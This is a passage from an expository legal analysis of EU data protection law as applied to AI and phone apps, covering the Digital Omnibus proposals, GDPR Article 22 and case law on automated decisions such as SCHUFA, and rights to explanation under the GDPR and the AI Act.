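This clause would suit a company that collects web pages and finds a few medical details among them. It is a poor fit for the assistant, because a phone maker that invites people to search their family messages should expect some of those messages to mention illness.

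The third clause concerns research. The GDPR already presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. The April draft would clarify that they need no additional compatibility test. It would also define scientific research for the first time, by features such as independence, a contribution to the public interest, a systematic method that meets ethical standards, and verifiable results. A university studying how families plan holidays could meet this definition, but a phone maker's laboratory that improves the company's next assistant and publishes nothing would struggle to do so. Much depends on how strictly the final text words independence and verifiability.

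### The dispute over Article 88bis

The main argument for the article is predictability. Opinion 28/2024 leaves nearly everything to case-by-case assessment, so a company can follow the EDPB's recommendations and still face a regulator that weighs the same facts differently. An article binds regulators and courts, unlike an EDPB opinion or a recital. Mikołaj Barczentewicz makes a broader version of this complaint in Truth on the Market, arguing that the Council's draft cuts back the statute and leaves more to the regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary.

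It is unclear how much certainty the wording would bring. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report on the Commission's proposal, criticises the vague condition "where appropriate" and the lack of any definition of the "operation" of AI. The missing definition matters a lot on phones. If every feature that calls a model counts as operating AI, the article would cover almost everything an assistant does with messages, not just training.

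The strongest criticism comes from noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded. Its *AI* (2026), published two days after the governments' agreement, argues that the text would automatically make processing "in the context of AI" lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for chats that are decades old. The organisation considers the added references to the right to object and to technical measures empty, since these duties apply anyway. It also expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data.

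noyb is right that the references add little. Its claim about automatic lawfulness goes too far if the balancing test survives, as KIberblick reports. The teachers' union federation behind ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) has a more careful version of the same objection. It accepts that Article 6 still gives children special weight, but fears that an article recognising AI development as a legitimate interest will tilt the balance by implying that such processing has great social value. Judges may well read it that way. The federation also objects that the leaked draft had lost the Commission's exclusion for children and its safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and objection.

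EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) was written in March, after the first compromise had removed some of the most contested changes. It already treated the AI clauses as an unresolved risk and called for the whole bill to be rejected. Criticism comes from the business side too. White cites an opinion piece by Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original AI clauses would have created more problems than they solved.

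Germany voted against the mandate but may still support the AI clause, as noyb says it does. In September, noyb published German comments that it described as favouring AI companies, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* attributes Germany's dissatisfaction partly to the missing impact assessment and the rules on repeated cookie requests.

For data already on a company's servers, whether the critics' fears are justified depends on how Article 88bis would interact with purpose limitation. The article concerns the legal basis, and a company with a legal basis can still breach Article 5(1)(b) by reusing data for an incompatible purpose. A company might argue that Article 88bis is itself a law permitting the new purpose, as Article 6(4) allows, but this would be a bold reading because such a law must be a necessary and proportionate way of protecting public interests, and Article 88bis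 contains no specific measure of that kind. Legislators could prevent this argument by adding a sentence stating that the compatibility test still applies. For messages still on the phone, the terminal equipment rule would continue to require consent in most cases.

### Combining data across a large platform's services

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, further limits platform companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Apple for iOS and Google for Android. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from third parties, or to use data from a core service in a separate service. It may not rely on contract or legitimate interests instead, and if the user refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose for a year. In April 2025 the Commission fined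 Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting combined data for advertising, without offering a proper alternative.

If the phone maker in the assistant example were a gatekeeper, it could not pass data the operating system derived from the holiday messages to a separate advertising or video service without the owner's consent, even if the compatibility test and Article 88bis both allowed it. The maker might argue that the assistant is part of the operating system, in which case moving data between the two would not count as use in another service.

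Whether training counts as combining data is less clear. In urgent proceedings, the Cologne court took the preliminary view that Meta was not combining data when it put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set, because it did not link the posts of the same person across the two services. An assistant that looks up one owner's messages, searches and purchases to answer a question does link them, and would be much closer to what Article 5(2) forbids.

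## When Article 22 restricts an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, even if the company collected all the data lawfully. The lender in the earlier example could have valid consent to read the list of installed apps, use it only for credit scoring, and still break the GDPR by letting its model reject applicants on its own.

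### Three tests

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the Court of Justice, the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Grouping faces in the photo example is not a decision about the guests, and neither is an assistant's lookup of a dentist's appointment. The lender's instant refusal is a decision under any interpretation. An instant approval could count too, because Article 22 does not require an unfavourable outcome.

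Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing depends on human involvement in the individual case. If a manager at a lender chooses the cut-off score but never considers any particular applicant, the refusals are still solely automated. A decision can also be solely automated without profiling. For example, an app that uses date of birth to reject everyone under 18 decides automatically without predicting anything about them.

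A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a contract or stopping a benefit. A loan refusal usually falls under "similarly significant" effects instead, since nobody has a general right to a loan. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, whether an effect is significant depends on how far the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against people. A profile that never leads to such a decision falls outside Article 22, though the rest of the GDPR still applies to it.

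### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition. If it is a right, the lender may refuse applicants automatically until one of them objects, and then has to handle that person's case differently. If it is a prohibition, the lender needs an exception before it refuses anyone automatically.

The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke rather than a ban. The article is in the GDPR's chapter on people's rights, and EU lawmakers wrote explicit bans elsewhere. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, and the EU directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit certain automated decisions. Luca Tosoni argued for this reading in a 2021 article, *The right to object to automated individual decisions*.

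The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a prohibition rather than a right people must invoke. One of its exceptions is explicit consent, which would have little point if a company could go ahead whenever people did not object. Many applicants also never learn that software refused them, so they could not invoke a right against the decision. The 2018 guidelines took this view, and the Court of Justice adopted it in *SCHUFA*, describing Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that individuals do not have to invoke.

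### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private company that supplies German banks and shops with information about consumers' creditworthiness. It computes a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay, by comparing them with groups of people with similar characteristics.

A bank refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether computing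 the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, OQ could not get the additional information that the GDPR requires about such decisions. SCHUFA would not have to provide it. The bank would have to, but it could not because it had received a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

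On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the Court concluded that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. It reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get round Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another act on it.

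SCHUFA responded that its customers do not, as a rule, base contracts on the score alone. That does not rebut the judgment, because a bank can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone. The Court did not say how strong the influence must be. It is clearly strong enough if a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases", but this would be much less certain if banks refused six in ten people with a low score.

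Under the ruling, a scoring company's legal position also depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be an automated decision if an online shop uses it to refuse payment by invoice, but only information if a loan officer reads it alongside payslips and a rental contract. The scoring company can write conditions of use into its contracts, but it does not see whether the loan officer follows them.

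#### Scores that an app computes

The lender's instant refusals would fall under Article 22 even without the *SCHUFA* judgment, because the lender both computes the score and refuses the loan. The judgment matters more when one company computes the score and another refuses the loan.

A scoring company might supply code that lenders build into their apps. The code would read data on the applicant's phone, compute the score there and send only the score to the lender. Article 22 does not depend on where the computation happens, so computing the score on the phone does not exempt it. If the scoring company decides which data the code reads and what the score is for, it is probably a controller, and the score is the company's own automated decision wherever lenders draw strongly on it. If the company only licenses software that each lender configures, responsibility probably rests with the lender.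 *SCHUFA* does not settle which applies in a given case, because nobody doubted that SCHUFA was a controller.

Since 2018, Apple has also computed a "device trust score" to help it detect fraud when an owner attempts a purchase. The score uses information such as the approximate number of calls and emails on the device. Declining a film rental because of the score would hardly affect the owner significantly. But if a phone maker offered such a score to banks, and the banks closed accounts because of it, the phone maker would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

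The judgment concerned a score that one company gave to another, but its reasoning also applies within a single organisation. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to an algorithm that the public employment service used to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Counsellors made the final decision, but the court considered that the algorithm's result could still be an automated decision if the counsellors relied heavily on it. In the lending example, staff decide the applications that the model does not refuse, and they can see the score. If they reject nearly everyone whose score is just above the cut-off, those refusals may be automated decisions as well.

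### One minute per refusal

A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 might have an employee confirm each refusal. If the model marks 480 applications a day for refusal, one employee working eight hours has at most one minute for each.

The model based its score on bank transactions, location history and a list of apps. In a minute, the employee can check that the file belongs to the right person, see the score and click "confirm", but cannot find out whether the model misread three months of transactions. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The employee's check does not meet this standard, so these refusals would still be solely automated decisions.

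If a proper review takes 12 minutes, one employee can do 40 a day and the lender needs 12 employees. The lender might give its one employee only the 40 applications closest to the cut-off. The other 440 applicants would then get no human decision, and Article 22 protects each of them individually. This could be easy to miss in the lender's records, because 12 minutes each for 40 applications and none for the other 440 also averages one minute per application.

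Even with enough time, an employee cannot review a decision properly if they have to ask a manager before departing from the score, or if the screen shows the score but not the transactions. How often staff overrule the model is a useful but ambiguous sign. An employee who overturns three refusals out of 480 may be confirming the rest blindly, or the model may be very good. The lender could check by adding 20 test files with known errors, such as a salary that the software missed because the employer had changed banks. If the employee catches only two, the review offers little protection.

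### Drivers and couriers managed by apps

Much of the case law on human involvement concerns people who work through a phone app, because the app assigns jobs, calculates pay and can lock workers out.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers, from the United Kingdom and Portugal, had lost their Uber accounts because Uber suspected them of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist risk team in Kraków had investigated before it closed the accounts, and in 2021 the district court had accepted this as genuine human involvement. The court of appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. It concluded that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

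This standard is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the company. Uber could show that it had a team and a procedure, but not what the team had contributed in particular cases. The lender with the single employee would have the same difficulty, because a log of 480 clicks doesn't show what the employee contributed to each decision.

In the cases about access to data, the court looked at routine decisions as well as dismissals. It treated Uber's automated allocation of trips and setting of fares as decisions under Article 22 because they directly affect what drivers earn. In the Ola case, it did the same for the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's system computed for its drivers. Losing a single trip costs a driver a few euros, but a system that allocates every trip can affect a whole month's income. The ruling therefore suggests that courts should assess the effect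 of an automated system over time, not only decision by decision.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a delivery company in the Glovo group, €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The case followed the death of a 26-year-old courier in a road accident while he was working in Florence. Foodinho later sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms.

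The Garante found that Foodinho's software gave couriers an "excellence score" and assigned their orders automatically. Foodinho had not ensured that couriers could obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest decisions, including decisions to block their accounts. The authority ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks an account, and banned it from further processing couriers' biometric data for facial recognition. It had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly over the same missing safeguards.

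Uber had difficulty proving human involvement, whereas Foodinho lacked safeguards for its automated decisions. A company that openly automates decisions still has duties to the people affected.

The newer Platform Work Directive goes beyond Article 22 for platform workers. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive, which does not cover borrowers or other users of phone apps.

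### The exceptions

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

#### Contract

The contract exception applies only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller. The 2018 guidelines interpret this narrowly, so a company must consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice also interpreted the similar wording in Article 6 strictly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract.

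The lender needs to assess applicants, but its staff already decide some applications, which suggests that people could decide the others. The lender's best reply is that a manual review can cost more than a small loan earns. A €200 loan for one month at 10% annual interest earns about €1.67, while a 12-minute review by an employee who costs €25 an hour comes to €5. If the lender had to review every refusal by hand, it might stop offering small loans or charge much more for them. The main dispute is whether cost can make an automated decision "necessary", and the legislators are now arguing about it.

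This exception does not easily cover a scoring company, which has no contract with the applicant. But the article refers to "a" controller rather than "the" controller, so the bank's contract might be enough. The scoring company would still have to show that the bank needed its score.

#### Law

EU or national law may authorise automated decisions if it also lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. In *SCHUFA*, the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left it to that court to decide. The German government proposed a replacement in 2024, but the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved early.

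The lender's duties under anti-money-laundering law do not authorise software to refuse loans to people who may not repay.

#### Explicit consent

Explicit consent requires the applicant to confirm clearly that software alone may decide, so agreeing to the lender's general terms is not enough. Consent must also be freely given, so the lender needs a real alternative for people who decline, such as a decision by an employee within two working days. This might work well in practice, since applicants in a hurry could choose the instant decision and the lender would need far fewer than 12 reviewers for the rest.

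A company that relies on contract or consent must also let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

#### Special category data

Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) forbids basing the decision on special category data unless the person has given explicit consent to the use of those data or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

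A list of installed apps can easily contain special category data. It may include a dating app for gay men, a prayer times app or an app for recording blood sugar. In 2022, in a case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, the Court held that data are special category data if someone's sexual orientation can be inferred from them. If the lender's model uses the list, contractual necessity is therefore not enough to justify the automated decision. Deleting the most revealing apps from the list would help, but the location history may still show weekly visits to a mosque or a clinic.

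For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive sets a stricter rule from 20 November 2026. It excludes special category data from assessments of creditworthiness, even if the borrower consents. It is therefore sensible for the lender to leave the list of apps and the location history out of the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would rewrite the opening of Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that companies may take them only in the three situations that are now exceptions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it.

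On paper, a prohibition with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission with three conditions. The difference would matter in doubtful cases, because courts read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to read the conditions narrowly if there were no right. The addition on contracts would have a more tangible effect by weakening the argument that the lender doesn't need automation because its staff could decide.

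EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". The warning goes further than the proposed text, which would keep the three conditions. It is more convincing for contracts than for the article as a whole, because most of what people do through an app involves a contract.

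Member states rejected the new structure early on. In an April 2026 note, the Presidency of the Council of the EU explained that, at the request of several governments, its second draft "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the point about contracts remained in Recital 38.

Under the recital, as explained in the draft mandate of 22 June, also from the Council of the EU, a company that relies on contractual necessity could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one.

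On a narrow reading, the recital may only rule out the view that automation must be the only possible method. Under that view the exception would never apply, since a human can always assess a loan application somehow. Courts could still ask whether human review would be reasonable. On a wider reading, the company does not have to consider human review at all and only has to compare one piece of software with another. The final sentence about automated solutions points towards the wider reading, since it does not mention human alternatives.

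The wider reading would remove the strongest objection to the lender's instant refusals. It would also benefit applicants, because a model that uses only bank transactions is less intrusive than one that also uses location history. If the simpler model predicted repayment equally well, the lender should choose it.

Governments kept the prohibition but adopted much of the Commission's position on the exception that matters most to businesses. They put that position only in a recital, which is not binding, so the Court of Justice could still insist on its strict understanding of "necessary". The Commission's binding wording would have been much harder for the Court to interpret narrowly.

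Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that too few governments backed the June draft for it to become their position. According to Rijo, in the final round of talks before the October mandate, governments strengthened the protection of trade secrets and added a Commission report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither change concerns Article 22, so the prohibition and the recital on contracts probably carried over. But governments changed other parts of the text between June and October, including the article on AI training, so the June wording is only a guide to the mandate.

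The Parliament's joint draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the whole bill, according to Rijo. For now, the lender has to justify its refusals under the current Article 22.

Neither the Commission's rewrite nor the Council's recital specifies how much a human reviewer must do. The lender whose reviewers have one minute per refusal would still be making solely automated decisions, although it might find them easier to justify as necessary for a contract.

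### A phone that estimates the owner's age and blocks an app

Suppose a model on the phone estimates from a selfie that the owner is under 16 and blocks a video app. No human is involved, and blocking the app is clearly a decision, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how serious the effects are.

If the owner can lift the block in two minutes by showing proof of age, the effect is probably too slight. If the block lasts for weeks, or affects an app the owner needs for work or banking, the effect could well be significant. The district court in the Uber case reasoned similarly in 2021, when it considered that a temporary block pending an investigation had no lasting effect. But the quick remedy is available only to people who have the right documents and are willing to show them to a phone maker.

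A small error rate can affect many people. If a phone maker has five million adult customers and the model mistakes 1% of them for children, it blocks 50,000 adults. The effect on each person is no more significant because so many are blocked, but some of them will probably depend on the app.

The phone maker is more likely to be a controller here than in the photo example, because it is enforcing a rule against the owner rather than helping them find a picture. Apple and Google also let apps ask for the owner's age range. If the phone passed on an estimate and the app's developer blocked everyone below the limit, the developer would be drawing strongly on the phone's result. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the estimate itself could then be the automated decision.

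None of the exceptions fits easily. A law that requires companies to keep children away from certain content does not necessarily authorise software to decide who is a child, and the law would also need to contain safeguards. The phone maker could ask adults for explicit consent, but it doesn't yet know who the adults are. According to Recital 71, automated decisions should not concern children at all. Under the 2018 guidelines, this is not an absolute ban, and such decisions may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare. There is a good argument that blocking harmful content for children meets that condition, at least if a wrongly blocked owner can quickly reach a human.

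The position is different if a parent has set the child's phone to refuse apps rated 16+, because the parent has made the decision about this particular child and the phone only carries it out.

### A phone that blocks a call as a scam

Some Pixel phones have a Google feature that uses an on-device model to analyse calls as they happen and warn the owner if one sounds like a scam. The owner still decides whether to hang up, even if most people follow the warning. If the phone ended the call by itself, no human would make that decision.

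Losing one call is rarely significant for the phone's owner, since a genuine caller can usually ring again or send a message. Losing a hospital's call about a transplant would be significant, but the law cannot sensibly treat every blocked call that way. An owner who turned on call blocking has also asked for it, although that is not necessarily explicit consent under Article 22.

The caller has not agreed to any of this. If one phone ends a call because of its audio, the caller loses little. But if phones report suspicious numbers to a server that adds them to a shared list, every phone using the list may start rejecting the same person. A self-employed plumber on such a list could lose most of their customers without knowing why. This comes close to *SCHUFA*, because the company compiling the list would produce a result that other people's phones rely on almost completely. The comparison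 isn't exact, because the Court was concerned with companies that used a score to decide on contracts. Here, the phones' owners are private individuals, and many of the lost calls would never have led to a contract.

The plumber would probably still have a good case, since losing a livelihood is at least as serious as losing a small loan. A limited company on the same list would not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

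## Rights to an explanation, to access and to contest

When Article 22 of the GDPR allows a company to make a decision automatically, the people affected can still ask for a human review and contest the result. It is hard to use those rights without knowing why the software produced that result, so the GDPR also gives people the right to access their data and to get information about the logic behind the decision.

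### Asking for a second look

Suppose the lending app refuses an applicant partly because her bank returned three direct debits unpaid, two of them because of a fault at the bank. If the lender relies on contractual necessity or explicit consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. An employee with the power to overturn the refusal must therefore look at her case and consider what she says about the fault.

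The employee may still refuse the loan, because Article 22(3) guarantees a proper second decision but not a favourable one. Under Article 12, the lender normally has a month to respond and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, which is slow for someone who needs €600 this week.

If none of the exceptions to Article 22 applies, the applicant can object that the automated refusal was unlawful in the first place.

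### The argument over explanations

Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, although the non-binding Recital 71 does. Articles 13, 14 and 15, which are binding, require a controller that takes automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide this information unprompted, and Article 15 requires it on request.

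In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions does not include a right to have a particular decision explained. Lawmakers mentioned such an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 15 also describe the required information in the same words, although a company giving notice under Article 13 has not yet made any decision. On this view, a lender only has to describe in general terms how its scoring works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that someone who has been refused a loan needs to know something about that refusal to do so.

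The Court of Justice settled most of this in 2025, in a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer identified as CK in the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment.

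D&B had given CK a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything else. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this information how D&B had arrived at its prediction.

The decision was final, but CK gained nothing from it. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, rejected her application because it thought D&B had done enough, although D&B had added nothing since the ruling. She challenged the council in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

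- the data about CK that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor; and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

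The information D&B had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court a particular reason to want the explanation checked. The court asked the Court of Justice how much a company must explain, whether the person must be able to verify the explanation, and how far trade secrets limit these duties.

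In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court relied mainly on the right's purpose, since people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

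To meet this duty, the company must explain which of the person's data it used in a way they can understand, however complex the system is. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, it suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

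Unlike the expert's list, the ruling gives CK no automatic right to the formula. But the Court held that, because D&B gave contradictory answers, CK can use her right of access to demand the second, worse profile if D&B produced one, and D&B must explain why it differs from the score she received.

### An explanation for the refused applicant

Assume that the lender scores people from 0 to 1,000 using only their bank transactions, having dropped the list of apps and the location history. An explanation that follows the Court's suggestion could look like this:

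> Our software refused your application for a €600 loan on 3 March. No employee looked at it. The software predicts how likely an applicant is to repay and refuses anyone who scores below 560. You scored 540. We used the transactions on your current account from 1 December to 28 February. Your score depended on four things: your income of €1,450 a month, your loan repayments of €310 a month, the 19 days on which your account was overdrawn, and the three direct debits that your bank returned unpaid. With everything else unchanged, you would have reached 560 if your bank had returned one direct debit instead of three, or if your account had been overdrawn on 9 days instead of 19, or if your income had been €1,950 a month. An employee would then have decided your application, and could still have refused it. If one of these figures is wrong or misleading, you can reply to this message. An employee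 who can change the decision will look at your case and answer within ten days. You can also ask for a copy of the transactions we used, and complain to the data protection authority.

This message is based on a simple model that subtracts 12 points for each returned direct debit and 2 for each overdrawn day, and adds 2 for every €50 of monthly income. With one returned debit, the applicant would have scored 564. She can now see that the bank's fault led to an instant refusal instead of a decision by an employee, and she can prove the fault with a letter from the bank.

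Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed this kind of explanation, called counterfactual explanation, with Chris Russell in 2017. A company can produce one even for a model that is too complicated to describe, by changing the inputs and running the model again.

The lender still chooses which changes to mention, and there are always others. One fewer returned debit and four fewer overdrawn days would also have brought the applicant to 560. When the effect of one input depends on the rest, the number of such combinations grows quickly, and a company could pick the ones that make its model look most reasonable. A counterfactual also reveals little about unfairness between groups. One applicant's letter would not show whether the model disadvantages seasonal workers by treating irregular income harshly.

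### When the company pleads a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law precludes such a rule, because the interests involved must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

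The lender has reason to worry about secrecy. If its score is a starting value plus a fixed number of points per unit of each of the four factors, the model has five unknown numbers. Each message like the one above gives one equation, because it includes an applicant's score and all four inputs. Five refused applicants with sufficiently different finances could pool their messages and calculate the whole model. Leaving out the score would not solve this, because the score is itself the applicant's personal data.

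But a model this simple is probably not much of a secret, and one with hundreds of inputs is far harder to reconstruct. The lender could also ask the authority to accept a message with rounded figures. It can no longer refuse on its own judgment alone.

The Court did not specify what happens in the meantime. The company must submit the material, but an applicant who is refused will usually have to complain before any authority asks for it. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation in 2025, when her case went back to the court in Vienna.

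### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the lending example, the deployer is the lender, even if it bought the model from somebody else.

Under Article 86, a person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

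The main difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 can also cover decisions taken by a human. Recital 171, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Applicants refused by an employee who had seen the score could therefore use Article 86, whereas under the GDPR they would first have to show that the employee had in effect followed the score. Article 86 adds little for the instant refusals, because its third paragraph, quoted on the reference page *Article 86*, limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right.

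The right's start date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not postpone Article 86, but it moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Before the amendment passed, the Commission told member states, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect as long as no system counts as high-risk. So an applicant refused by an employee today cannot yet use the right.

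Some applicants may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender that introduces its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could argue that Article 86 never applies to it. Lenders retrain their models on new data, so a borrower's right to an explanation could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

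### When the company says it cannot find you

These rights depend on the controller being able to connect the person asking with the data. Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify people for its purposes does not have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the person asking, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access, correction, erasure and portability, do not apply. Article 12 allows it to refuse requests under Article 22 for the same reason. The person can restore these rights by supplying information that makes identification possible.

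An assistant may infer from its owner's messages that she is looking for a new job and store this in a profile on her phone. If she asks the phone maker for a copy, it can truthfully reply that it has no such profile. The maker has no duty to give her access unless it is a controller, in which case the sensible answer is to let her see the profile on the phone. Recital 63 encourages controllers to give people direct access to their data through a secure system where possible, and a settings page that lists the assistant's inferences would serve the same purpose.

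The owner can request even less from a sealed server, since it keeps neither the request nor any record of who sent it. Recital 64 of the GDPR discourages controllers from keeping personal data only to answer possible later requests, so the maker's approach is consistent with the regulation. But deletion, while protecting the owner from a leak, also removes any evidence that the assistant sent too much or inferred something false. The phone could keep that evidence instead, for example as a record of each request encrypted with the owner's key. Apple partly does this by letting owners export a report of requests sent to its servers.

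*When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018), by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Jef Ausloos, describes the conflict and uses Apple's voice assistant Siri as one of its cases. Apple stored recordings under a random identifier rather than the customer's account, and for that reason would not provide them in response to access requests. Veale, Binns and Ausloos accepted that storing recordings this way reduces some risks, but objected that a voice recording can still identify the speaker to anyone who obtains it, so the people recorded lose their rights while some of the risk remains.

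Article 11 is an almost complete barrier for other people who appear in a user's data. The aunt whose message went to a server with the holiday request has no account with the phone maker. The maker could find her only by searching its customers' requests, which a sealed system prevents. It could find a guest at the birthday party only by searching customers' albums. Either search would be more intrusive than the original processing.

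Article 11 applies only when a company cannot identify the person concerned, a limit that companies may overlook. If a lender's model runs on the applicant's phone, sends back only the score and deletes the inputs, the lender cannot explain a refusal afterwards. Article 11 does not excuse this, because the lender knows whom it refused. The lender therefore cannot meet its duty under Article 15, and it would do better to have the phone write the explanation before deleting the inputs.

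### How companies answer requests

Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann tested the right of access by sending requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, between 19% and 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply, and between 15% and 53% fulfilled the request. The success rate fell between the date the GDPR began to apply and the end of the study. Between 7% and 13% of the answers contained deceptive or misleading statements.

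An explanation is harder to give than a copy of account data. For a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues had volunteers ask 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they had set the volunteers' premiums. The answers had many gaps. The researchers pointed out that the GDPR's language versions describe "meaningful" information differently, which could lead companies to interpret their duty differently. Those differences are a weaker excuse since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court noted them and treated the various meanings as complementary.

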